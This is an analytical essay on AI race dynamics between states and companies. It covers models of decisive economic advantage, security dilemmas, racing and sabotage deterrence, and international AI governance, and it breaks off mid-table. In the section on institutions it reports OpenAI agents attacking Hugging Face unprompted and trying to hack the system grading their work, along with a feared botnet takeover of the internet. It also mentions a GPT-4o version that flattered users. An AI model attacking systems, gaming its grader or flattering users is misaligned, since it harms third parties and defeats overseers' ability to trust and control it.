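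Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that diffusion might be too slow to help. Engineers need time to work out how a new product was made and build their own version. If this takes six months and AI has made the leader's progress 100 times faster, the leader will by then have made what used to be 50 years of progress, and the copy will be obsolete. Kokotajlo also expects spying to become harder once AI systems, rather than people, hold the secrets.

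Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, so they could copy faster. Much of the disagreement is about which AI they would have. Kokotajlo expects the leader to keep its best systems, which would leave followers with AI that is months behind and much slower at research. Davidson expects competing companies to sell good AI abroad unless a government stops them. If Davidson is right about the sales, a German company could use American AI to copy American robots.

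Kokotajlo's reply draws on his earlier *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), which assumes that AI will transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that a 30-year lead in the industrial era would have been enough to conquer the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times that pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. He put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

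No country turned its lead into lasting dominance in the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its machinery secret, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks a company can keep secrets better than a whole economy can. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to build its own bomb.

He later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. When research speeds up, the same lead in ideas becomes a shorter lead in time. Suppose a company has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 100 ideas a year. The company is one year ahead. If AI lets the rival discover 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the company only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, it would need 1,000 ideas that the rival lacks.

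If every project keeps its ideas secret, the leader develops new ones fast enough to keep its lead in time constant, but if most new ideas are public, all projects speed up and the lead shrinks. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a transition would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. He still thought dominance was possible, particularly if about 30 per cent of the important research took place inside one company.

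This correction also applies to Davidson's equation, in which no ideas cross borders. In the worked example, the smaller economy always reaches each level of output exactly 100 years after the larger one. Any sharing of ideas would shorten that delay.

### RAND's model of a widening gap

Sytsma's model includes diffusion from the start. It tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much of their economy's work AI does) and hardware (how many chips, data centres and power supplies they have to run AI). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's level and the follower's, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

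With plenty of hardware, and once the initial head start has faded, two equations describe the competition:

Yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

Yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

When the two λ terms are negative, they pull the gaps towards zero, as followers copy the leader's technology and the leader runs out of new places to use AI. The other two terms, β and ρ, are feedbacks. β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, as when a company learns from its system's mistakes in thousands of hospitals. ρ measures how much a country's use of AI grows when its AI improves.

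If both λ terms are negative, the gaps widen when

β × ρ > λx × λz

To see why, set the stabilising rates at −0.15 for technology and −0.20 for deployment, and both feedbacks at 0.2. A technology gap of 1 adds 0.2 a year to the deployment gap, which loses a fifth of its size each year, so it settles at about 1. That deployment gap then adds 0.2 a year to the technology gap, while diffusion removes only 0.15. The lead grows. Small changes in the feedbacks make a very large difference:

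| β and ρ | β × ρ | λx × λz | Change in log gap per year | Time for a twofold lead to become 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 each | 0.01 | 0.03 | −7.2% | Never |
| 0.2 each | 0.04 | 0.03 | +2.7% | About 71 years |
| 0.5 each | 0.25 | 0.03 | +33% | About 6 years |

The last row cannot describe a real economy for long, because after 20 years the ratio between leader and follower would have more than 200 digits. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that the gap would stop growing at some very large size if followers caught up faster when they were further behind.

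The condition for widening gaps is what Sytsma calls a development flywheel. It does not require AI that improves itself, and it can operate even while technology spreads to the follower. The other two routes to a decisive economic advantage are:

- **An intelligence explosion.** The leader uses its better AI to improve AI faster than the follower can, so λx is positive and the technology gap feeds itself.
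- **A hardware moat.** Hardware is scarce, and the leader spends its extra income on more of it. It can then run more AI, learn more from using it and earn still more.

A hardware moat depends heavily on how much a country invests. The condition is β × μ > λx × (λh + μ), where μ measures how strongly extra income feeds into hardware, and λx and λh are the rates at which technology and hardware leads fade. Suppose technology leads fade at 0.15 a year and hardware leads at 0.20. With μ at 0.1, which Sytsma compares to wartime mobilisation, β needs to exceed only 0.15. With μ at 0.003, closer to recent spending, β would have to be almost 10, far above the maximum of 1 in Sytsma's range.

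### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs, the gaps closed. In most of the rest, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The share of runs that reached this ratio ranged from 39 per cent, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62 per cent, with a two-year head start and fast investment. A longer head start made gaps this large more common but hardly changed how often the gaps widened.

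A 100-fold gap after 20 years means the leader grew about 26 percentage points faster each year. In runs where the gap was growing but had not reached 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. A government might find it very hard to tell such a widening gap from an ordinary lead.

Nearly all of the extreme outcomes (1,942) involved an intelligence explosion, while a hardware moat drove 80 and a development flywheel only 2. Flywheels were rare because growing use of AI usually ran into a shortage of hardware. In a short essay with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

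These results depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The model draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so technology is self-reinforcing in 62.5 per cent of runs by assumption. Sytsma does not compare these runs with the rest, but by a rough calculation from the published totals, almost four fifths of them reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others.

The ranges for β and ρ are even less certain. Sytsma says that these feedbacks have no empirical precedent and draws both evenly from 0 to 1. Another calculation, not in the report, tests this choice under conditions that favour the follower, with plentiful hardware and both stabilising rates at their strongest (−0.30 for technology and −0.36 for deployment). The product of these rates is 0.108, and a draw diverges if β × ρ is larger than that. The chance of this is 1 − c + c × ln(c), where c is 0.108, or about 65 per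 cent. If each feedback were drawn from 0 to 0.3 instead, no draws would diverge, because β × ρ could not exceed 0.09.

Sytsma tested the model's robustness mainly by changing the inputs of five example scenarios by 20 per cent and by trying different thresholds for an extreme gap. Those tests show that the examples do not depend on exact values, but not whether the real feedbacks are closer to 0.1 or 0.5. The simulations are good evidence that lasting dominance is possible without an intelligence explosion, though the percentages are very weak evidence of how likely it is.

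### When the follower tries to stop it

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could prevent the extreme outcomes. Each test began when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. One policy, full-stack denial, combined tight controls on advanced chips with other limits on the leader's infrastructure. Another, ecosystem containment, used technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on market access to reduce other countries' use of the leader's AI.

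| Route to dominance | Policy | 100-fold gap avoided, weak version | 100-fold gap avoided, strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 3% | 11.5% |
| Intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| No intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 30% | 93% |
| No intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 10% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to stop an intelligence explosion, it delayed the 100-fold gap by little more than a year on average. It worked better when the follower began it early, preventing about a quarter of these cases. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than strength. Strength clearly mattered too, since without an intelligence explosion, strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial, even though both began at the same point.

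Strong denial may have failed against an intelligence explosion partly because Sytsma assumed it would have a small effect. It lowers λx by 0.06, while the positive values of λx run up to 0.5. If those values were evenly spread, the policy would turn about 12 per cent of them negative, close to the 11.5 per cent of cases where it worked. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would probably have done better.

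The tests also leave out whether the follower could carry out these policies. A country with a fifth of the leader's income can deny the leader chips only if that country or an ally supplies something the leader needs. The Netherlands could do this through ASML, but most countries have nothing comparable.

These results are in some tension with Sytsma's definition of a decisive economic advantage as one that the follower's feasible policies cannot undo. Strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, so if that policy was feasible, many of those leads were not decisive. Sytsma's conclusion that such an advantage need not be permanent is more cautious than the definition.

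The model is also limited to two economies, so followers cannot form alliances or pool their chips. It assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, that the feedbacks stay constant for 20 years, and that AI systems reliably do what their owners want. Sytsma shows separately that a decisive advantage could still arise if AI replaced people only partly, though its timing would change. The report does not predict when such AI will arrive or judge whether one country's dominance would be good or bad.

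### How often the lead changes hands

AI model rankings offer some evidence that leads are short. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for just over three months, second only to GPT-4. If a leading model gave its developer a strong self-reinforcing advantage, one would expect longer stays.

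This is good evidence about models and companies but weaker evidence about countries. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and o1 all came from American companies, so the lead could change hands repeatedly without leaving the United States. The short lag between closed and open-weight models is better evidence that AI capabilities spread between countries.

Neither measure covers deployment or hardware. Sytsma points out that DeepSeek's efficient R1 model narrowed the gap in capability, but not necessarily the gaps in deployment and hardware. A country could match the best American model and still lack the chips to run it across its economy. Rankings also cover only models that outsiders can test. If a company used a much better model for its own research before releasing it, the rankings would not show the most important lead.

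### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The main evidence that leads in AI could last longer is that AI seems to be helping to build its successors. For example, METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, and OpenAI's agents are succeeding more often at short research tasks.

There are good reasons to doubt that these signs show an intelligence explosion. A company can also speed up by adding chips and staff, outsiders cannot check METR's estimate properly, and OpenAI's agents still failed more often than they succeeded.

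Even a real doubling of one company's pace would not show that its lead was growing. If its rivals also doubled their pace, its lead in time would shrink, as in Kokotajlo's example. An intelligence explosion in Sytsma's sense requires the leader to gain more from its AI than the follower gains from its own.

Sytsma's upper limit for λx shows how many assumptions separate a company's research speed from a country's lead. Sytsma starts with AI software that improves at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, equivalent to doubling every six months. Automated research makes this four times as fast, half of software progress counts towards the quality of a country's technology, and a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lead after rivals have copied what they can:

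0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5. Replacing the factor of four with METR's estimate of a doubling would give about 0.18, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would give 0.05 to 0.35. But the calculation assumes that only the leader has automated its research. It also depends on the quarter that survives copying, which nobody has measured. If rivals could copy everything, the result would be zero.

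Another problem is that the calculation estimates how much the leader adds to the logarithmic gap in a year, but the model uses the result as the gap's proportional growth rate. The two are the same only when the gap equals 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. Beyond that point, the model makes the leader pull away faster and faster, which a fixed speed-up in research would not do.

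If the gap between countries, measured in months, grew while research sped up on both sides, that would be better evidence of a self-reinforcing lead. Sytsma warns that a follower who waits for definitive evidence may find it is too late to respond. A government that takes this warning seriously may act on its fear of a rival's dominance long before anyone can tell whether the fear is justified.

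## How competition for AI makes states less secure

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI will usually try to build better AI of its own. The rival cannot be sure what the new systems are for, so it speeds up too, and both end up facing a stronger opponent. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to be safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. It can arise even if neither state wants to attack the other.

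The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. AI makes them hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in a rival's. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) applies Jervis's idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. RAND published the collection with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In her chapter, Sarah Kreps points out that outsiders can count missiles by satellite but cannot easily assess progress in AI, which is mostly in data, code and private computing clusters.

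### Arms races, technology races and falling standards

People use "AI race" for several kinds of contest. An arms race is a competition for more or better weapons. Dafoe thinks "arms race" mostly misdescribes competition over AI, because governments compete mainly over supply chains, infrastructure, industry, science and prestige. He prefers "strategic technology competition", which one could also call a technology race. In a race to the bottom, competitors take risks they would otherwise avoid because they expect to gain a lot from being ahead.

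A technology race does not have to become a race to the bottom on safety standards. Two countries can compete to build power stations for data centres without skipping safety tests. Dafoe's examples of falling standards come from business. Boeing's handling of its 737 MAX airliner and Uber's rush to catch up in self-driving cars both ended in deaths.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, sees the same pressure on AI companies. In his chapter of the 2025 collection, he notes that outside testers once had many months with some models before release, but by then had a few days to a few weeks. The companies' experience could explain some of the change, but he argues that if it did, they would release fewer models with known faults. OpenAI had recently withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also stated in their safety policies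 that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

Competition can also weaken values other than safety, a process Dafoe calls value erosion. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A government that accepted this argument would give up some domestic competition to gain an advantage abroad.

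### Acting on beliefs about a rival

A state can start a war because it wrongly believes that a rival has a lead in AI. Suppose attacking the rival's data centres would do the state 10 units of harm, and the rival's dominance would do it 100. If the attack is certain to work, it will seem worthwhile once the state believes the chance of dominance is above 10 per cent, even if the true chance is 1 per cent. If the attack would work only half the time, the state would have to believe the chance of dominance was above 20 per cent.

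In the same collection, James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, shares Winter-Levy and Lalwani's doubts about a first strike on a nuclear power, since the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. But Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor, warns that fear of such an attack could still provoke a preventive strike.

Rivals may also misjudge each other's caution. Dafoe says organisations can convince themselves that their own work is safer than everyone else's. If two governments do this, each thinks the other is reckless and takes more risks in response.

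Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that in simulation games of AI races, players who represent governments and see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), written by the games' developers, identifies theft of model parameters or algorithmic secrets as one of the most common events in the games. Players do not suffer the consequences of a real war, so the games are better evidence of which moves people find plausible than of how often governments would make them.

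### Bidding up the risk

To estimate how much danger rational leaders would accept, Dafoe starts from a game called the war of attrition. Two players want the same prize, and both suffer growing losses until one gives up. Economists treat this as a kind of all-pay auction, in which the loser pays as well as the winner. In an AI race, the players' bids are the risks they accept, such as the risk of war.

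Dafoe cites a standard result that each player pays, on average, a third of the prize's expected value. It is easiest to derive if each player knows only what the prize is worth to itself, and this value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1:

1. A player with value v wins if the other's value is lower, which has probability v. Call the player's average payment m(v).
2. The player could instead bid as if its value were some other number, w. It would then win with probability w and pay m(w), for an average gain of v × w − m(w).
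3. In equilibrium, no player gains by such pretence, so the gain must be largest at w = v. This requires m to rise at rate v. Since a player with value 0 pays nothing, m(v) = v²/2.
4. The average of v²/2 over all values from 0 to 1 is 1/6. The average value of the prize is 1/2, so each player pays a third of it.

Dafoe then supposes that a leader sees the stakes as existential, so that winning would be as great a gain as nuclear war would be a loss. He concludes that this leader should be willing to race even if the chance of nuclear war were as high as 33 per cent.

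This step does not follow, because a third is an average over many contests, not the point at which a player stops. A player who values the prize at v gives up when its losses reach −v − ln(1 − v), which is about 0.19 for a value of 0.5 but 1.40 for a value of 0.9. The player with the higher value goes past what the prize is worth to it because it cannot recover what it has already lost. If the loss from nuclear war is 0.5, the prize's average value, then in about 9 per cent of contests both players would bid a chance of war above 100 per cent, which is impossible.

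Another difficulty is that the winner of an auction keeps the prize, whereas a nuclear war would probably destroy it. Suppose war is worth 0 to a leader, the status quo 1 and victory 2. If yielding would preserve the status quo, and standing firm would bring victory unless war broke out, the leader should stand firm as long as the risk of war is below 50 per cent. If yielding were as bad as war, the leader should accept almost any risk. How much risk leaders should accept therefore depends heavily on what they think would happen if they yielded.

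Dafoe calls the model a starting point and expects a real race to be more dangerous. The model assumes that both players understand the game, but leaders may be new to it. He repeats an economists' joke that the way to raise $100 is to hold an all-pay auction for $10, because some bidders will not recognize the trap in time. Leaders may also be overconfident, care about winning for its own sake, or fear that their regime would fall if they backed down. They also have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk.

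Knowing more about the rival would not necessarily help. If both players knew the prize was worth 1/2 to each of them, each would spend 1/4 on average in the symmetric equilibrium, which is half the prize's value instead of a third.

### More racers and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found a similar effect in a model of teams that can skip precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

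Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ / (e × n). Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with µ, because a higher µ makes skill matter more than taking risks.

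Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum:

| µ | Teams | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, but not when µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Making capabilities public can also reduce the risk if enmity (e) is low. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability to 67 per cent when all capabilities are public.

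When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader far enough ahead can take every precaution, which gives some support to the view that the safest race is one the right country wins easily. But in the model, the second team cannot attack the leader, steal its work or ask an ally for chips.

The information in the model is also only about capability. A government that could see how carefully its rival was working might feel less need to cut corners, but the model does not test this.

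### When caution becomes the better strategy

Many writers describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither competed. The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the game with nuclear weapons. Building them costs 1 unit, and a state that has them can take 2 from a state that does not. A state that builds alone gains 1 and its rival loses 2, so each has a reason to build. If both build, each loses 1.

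Some models find that a state loses security by pausing AI development alone because they leave out disasters that would harm both states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for example, measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This measure always falls when a state pauses and its rival continues, so it cannot show when fear of a shared disaster would change either state's choice.

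*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected cost, c, from accidents, misuse and war.

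If its rival is cautious, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains from this only if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

When this condition holds, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, it becomes a coordination game, in which each country prefers caution if it expects caution from the other. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 12, so a shared cost of 8 would not stop the race, but a cost of 20 would make mutual caution stable. Faster diffusion can also make mutual caution stable. If the second country received 70 instead of 40, the gain would fall to 6, and a cost of 8 would be enough.

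Even then, the countries could get stuck in a race. If one accelerates, both face the harm, so the other loses nothing more by accelerating too. Each needs good reason to believe that the other is being cautious, which is why the RAND report stresses verification, or ways to check that a rival complies.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose between caution and acceleration in each round until one reaches AGI. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI seems far off and the countries gain more from cautious progress in the meantime. They can also agree that if either accelerates, both will do so from then on. That threat works only if they can detect cheating and expect enough future rounds for the punishment to deter it.

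*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI). It finds that cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but that the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike to the model makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation to limit the spread of AGI becomes possible only when the model includes existential and other widespread risks that build up over time.

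In both RAND studies, a large enough shared danger can change which strategy is better, but repeated interaction helps cooperation in one study and hurts it in the other. Whether repetition helps in practice would depend partly on whether a country that cheated could reach a decisive breakthrough before its rival responded.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also models the choice between racing and pausing using cost thresholds, and argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. None of these studies can establish which side of the threshold the United States and China are on, because that depends on their governments' estimates of the danger and of what they would gain by being first. Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from the observation that both countries are speeding up investment while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Acknowledging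 the danger is therefore not enough to make them pause if each expects the other to continue.

### Threats of sabotage

A state that cannot win the race or negotiate an end to it might try to stop the leader by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that this threat will deter bids for dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

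The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains why rivals would sabotage a state's project to build superintelligence, or threaten to. The state could use a superintelligence it controls to undermine its rivals' security, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a model's training to physical attacks on data centres.

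For the threat to deter anyone, rivals must be able to see a bid for dominance in time and stop it, and the state making the bid must believe that they would try. Critics dispute all of this:

- **Seeing a bid.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation of a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. A better training method might not require a new building that a satellite could photograph.
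- **Knowing when to act.** MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that MAIM's red lines are unclear and hard to monitor. If a state does not know which step will trigger an attack, it may cross the line by accident.
- **Stopping it.** MIRI also questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress. A damaged training run can start again, and an attacker may not know about every copy of the model.
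- **Believing the threat.** A RAND researcher, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds the basic threat not credible, because neither the United States nor China could strike the other effectively enough without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They expect threats of sabotage regardless, and argue that suitable measures could make the situation more stable. MIRI accepts their account of the underlying rivalry. Their argument is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it does not answer the objection that sabotage might fail, because a state can attack out of desperation without having deterred anyone.

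Mueller adds that protecting an AI project from attack is difficult in practice. States can hide the project, strengthen its buildings or keep spare capacity, but hiding it makes rivals less certain how advanced it is. They can threaten to retaliate, but may not know whom to punish after a cyberattack or an act of sabotage. Mueller also considers rewarding rivals for restraint, for example by sharing technology, so that they would have something to lose by attacking.

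### Before or after the breakthrough

Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the long one before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more open race would shorten this period. Once AGI arrives, she expects it to make crises safer by helping leaders foresee how an opponent would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

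Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it leaves less time for testing, security and diplomacy. He also expects AI to make it easier to launch cyberattacks and use biological weapons before states have agreed on how to respond.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because their forecasts differ. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a very long period of uncertainty. Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the period that worries Kreps will be short whatever governments do.

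Kreps's proposal also requires governments to observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She admits that a state that discloses this information alone could lose an advantage to one that keeps it secret. A fast, secret race would combine the danger she describes with the one Brundage describes. Even friendly outsiders have trouble seeing enough, as METR found when Anthropic removed most of its best evidence from publication.

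### Doubts about the race

Some sceptics accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that states are racing for a single prize. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the first AGI. They also acknowledge that the second country might benefit more than the first, by copying its successes and avoiding its mistakes. In their model, B would then be larger than A, and each country would do better to hold back, regardless of what the other did. The short lag between closed and open-weight models makes this advantage for the second country more plausible for ordinary commercial uses than for a secret military breakthrough.

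Others think that competition can reward safety. A reader of *Racing to the Precipice* suggested in the LessWrong thread *AI arms race* that AI may need some safety features just to be effective in the real world. This gives developers a reason to prevent faults that their customers would notice, but much less reason to prevent rare disasters that would mostly harm other people. Abraham and colleagues add that small accidents could cause a public backlash that slows a reckless country down.

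*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management are central to a competitive national strategy. On this view, a country that recovers quickly from failures can keep using AI while a more careless rival has to stop and repair the damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. The strategy includes a more resilient AI industry and defences against AI-enabled weapons.

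Such defences could ease the security dilemma if rivals can recognise them as defensive. Backup power for hospitals threatens nobody, but a rival might see a system that detects and disables hostile AI agents as preparation for an attack, and would have to decide whether to believe the other state's assurance that it is defensive.

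## Why states and companies ask for international rules, and why some refuse

A government that doubts a rival's assurances about AI can build more AI of its own, or it can ask for rules that let each side check the other. Several governments and AI companies asked for international rules in 2026, but they wanted different rules for different reasons. The United States, which leads in AI, rejected the most ambitious proposals.

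### Need, demand and supply

If AI endangers everyone, there is a need for international rules, meaning that common rules would reduce some harm, whether or not anyone has noticed it. But a need does not guarantee that rules will follow. There is demand when states want rules enough to give something up for them, such as money, secrecy or freedom of action, and supply when someone is able and willing to organise them.

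A small country may need protection from AI agents that attack hospital computers even if none of its ministers has heard of such agents yet. There is demand as well as need if its government later offers to open its data centres to inspectors in return for a treaty. But no treaty will follow unless some state pays for the negotiations and persuades the others to join.

In *The Demand for International Regimes*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1982) argued that the popular theory of hegemonic stability explains only the supply of international regimes, not the demand for them. A regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures that shape what states expect of one another, such as the rules of world trade. The theory holds that strong regimes depend on one dominant state, which gains enough from order to provide it. By that theory alone, regimes should have collapsed as American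 dominance declined in the 1970s, but they did not.

Keohane calls supply and demand a metaphor, because the same states usually both demand and supply regimes. A government will organise a regime only if it expects to gain more from it than it puts into organising it. A regime that would benefit the whole world may never start, because no single government would gain enough.

China's plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization fits this account. President Xi Jinping promoted it in November 2025 at a summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum with 21 members. He said it could make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. A founder and host can expect more influence over the rules than countries that join later,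 which gives Beijing a reason to bear the cost.

### Why states might want more than separate deals

States could also deal with each AI problem in a separate agreement. Keohane uses a result from economics to explain why they might want a regime as well. The economist Ronald Coase showed that people who harm one another can reach an efficient deal by themselves if the law settles who is liable, everyone has perfect information, and bargaining takes no time, effort or money. World politics never meets these conditions. Regimes rarely create liability that anyone can enforce, but they can improve information and make bargaining easier.

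Suppose a separate agreement costs 10 units to negotiate, an agreement within a regime costs 4, and setting up the regime costs 60. For n agreements, the regime is worth having if

10n > 4n + 60

so it pays for itself only if states want more than 10 agreements. Keohane therefore expects more demand for regimes where there are many connected issues, a condition he calls high issue density.

AI seems to be a field with several connected issues. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks with China might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The two governments also disagree about chip exports and military uses of AI. A regime that covers several issues lets a state accept a loss on one in return for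 a gain on another. But the connections between issues can also make a regime harder to create, as they did in the long negotiations over the law of the sea in the 1970s.

Poor information can prevent an agreement even when everyone would benefit. Keohane compares states to buyers of used cars, who may refuse a fair price because they cannot judge the car. A country without a frontier developer may be unable to tell whether a proposed safety standard would protect its citizens or only the companies that already meet it. Agreements can also make people careless, as insurance sometimes does. A company that expects other countries to help contain its runaway agents has less reason to test them. A government may also promise restraint it cannot deliver, perhaps because it does not control its own AI companies.

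A regime that supplies reliable information reduces these problems, so Keohane expects states to value it more. He also expects governments that hide how they make decisions to have more trouble finding partners, which is a disadvantage for any state that develops AI in secret.

Keohane borrows a model of cartels from the economist Oliver Williamson to explain why regimes last. Firms need very good conditions to start cooperating, but they keep cooperating in much worse ones. If states behave similarly, the first AI agreement will be the hardest to reach, and even a modest one could make later agreements easier.

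### What an institution would have to do

The functional approach to institutions is to identify a harm and then work out what kind of body could deal with it. Dafoe uses this approach to test whether an institution fits a problem.

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimates that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

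An institution that could prevent this would need:

- **Territory:** access wherever frontier developers work, and contacts wherever their agents could do damage, which is nearly everywhere.
- **Subject:** authority over training and testing inside companies as well as over attacks on the internet.
- **Representation:** a voice for the countries where victims live, most of which have no frontier developer.
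- **Technical competence:** staff who can examine a frontier model and its training.
- **Institutional competence:** procedures that work within hours and keep company secrets safe.
- **Influence:** a way to make a company stop a dangerous training run.

An American regulator could influence most of the leading companies but would not represent victims abroad. A United Nations agency could represent those victims, but it would have little power over the companies unless Washington and Beijing granted it. Amodei proposes that democracies coordinate among themselves as a step towards global coordination. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that if the risks are as large as he believes, governance must extend beyond one coalition. The paper proposes giving the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards for testing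 and reporting.

The functional approach describes what would work and does not predict what states will build. Keohane notes the same limit in his own theory: what a regime would do for states helps explain why they might want one, but does not mean that one must appear.

### Safety, independence and a share of the benefits

Governments that call for AI governance may want protection from accidents and misuse, protection from another state's dominance, or a share of the benefits. An institution that meets one of these demands may do nothing to meet the others.

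| Demand | Who must take part | Main task of the institution |
|---|---|---|
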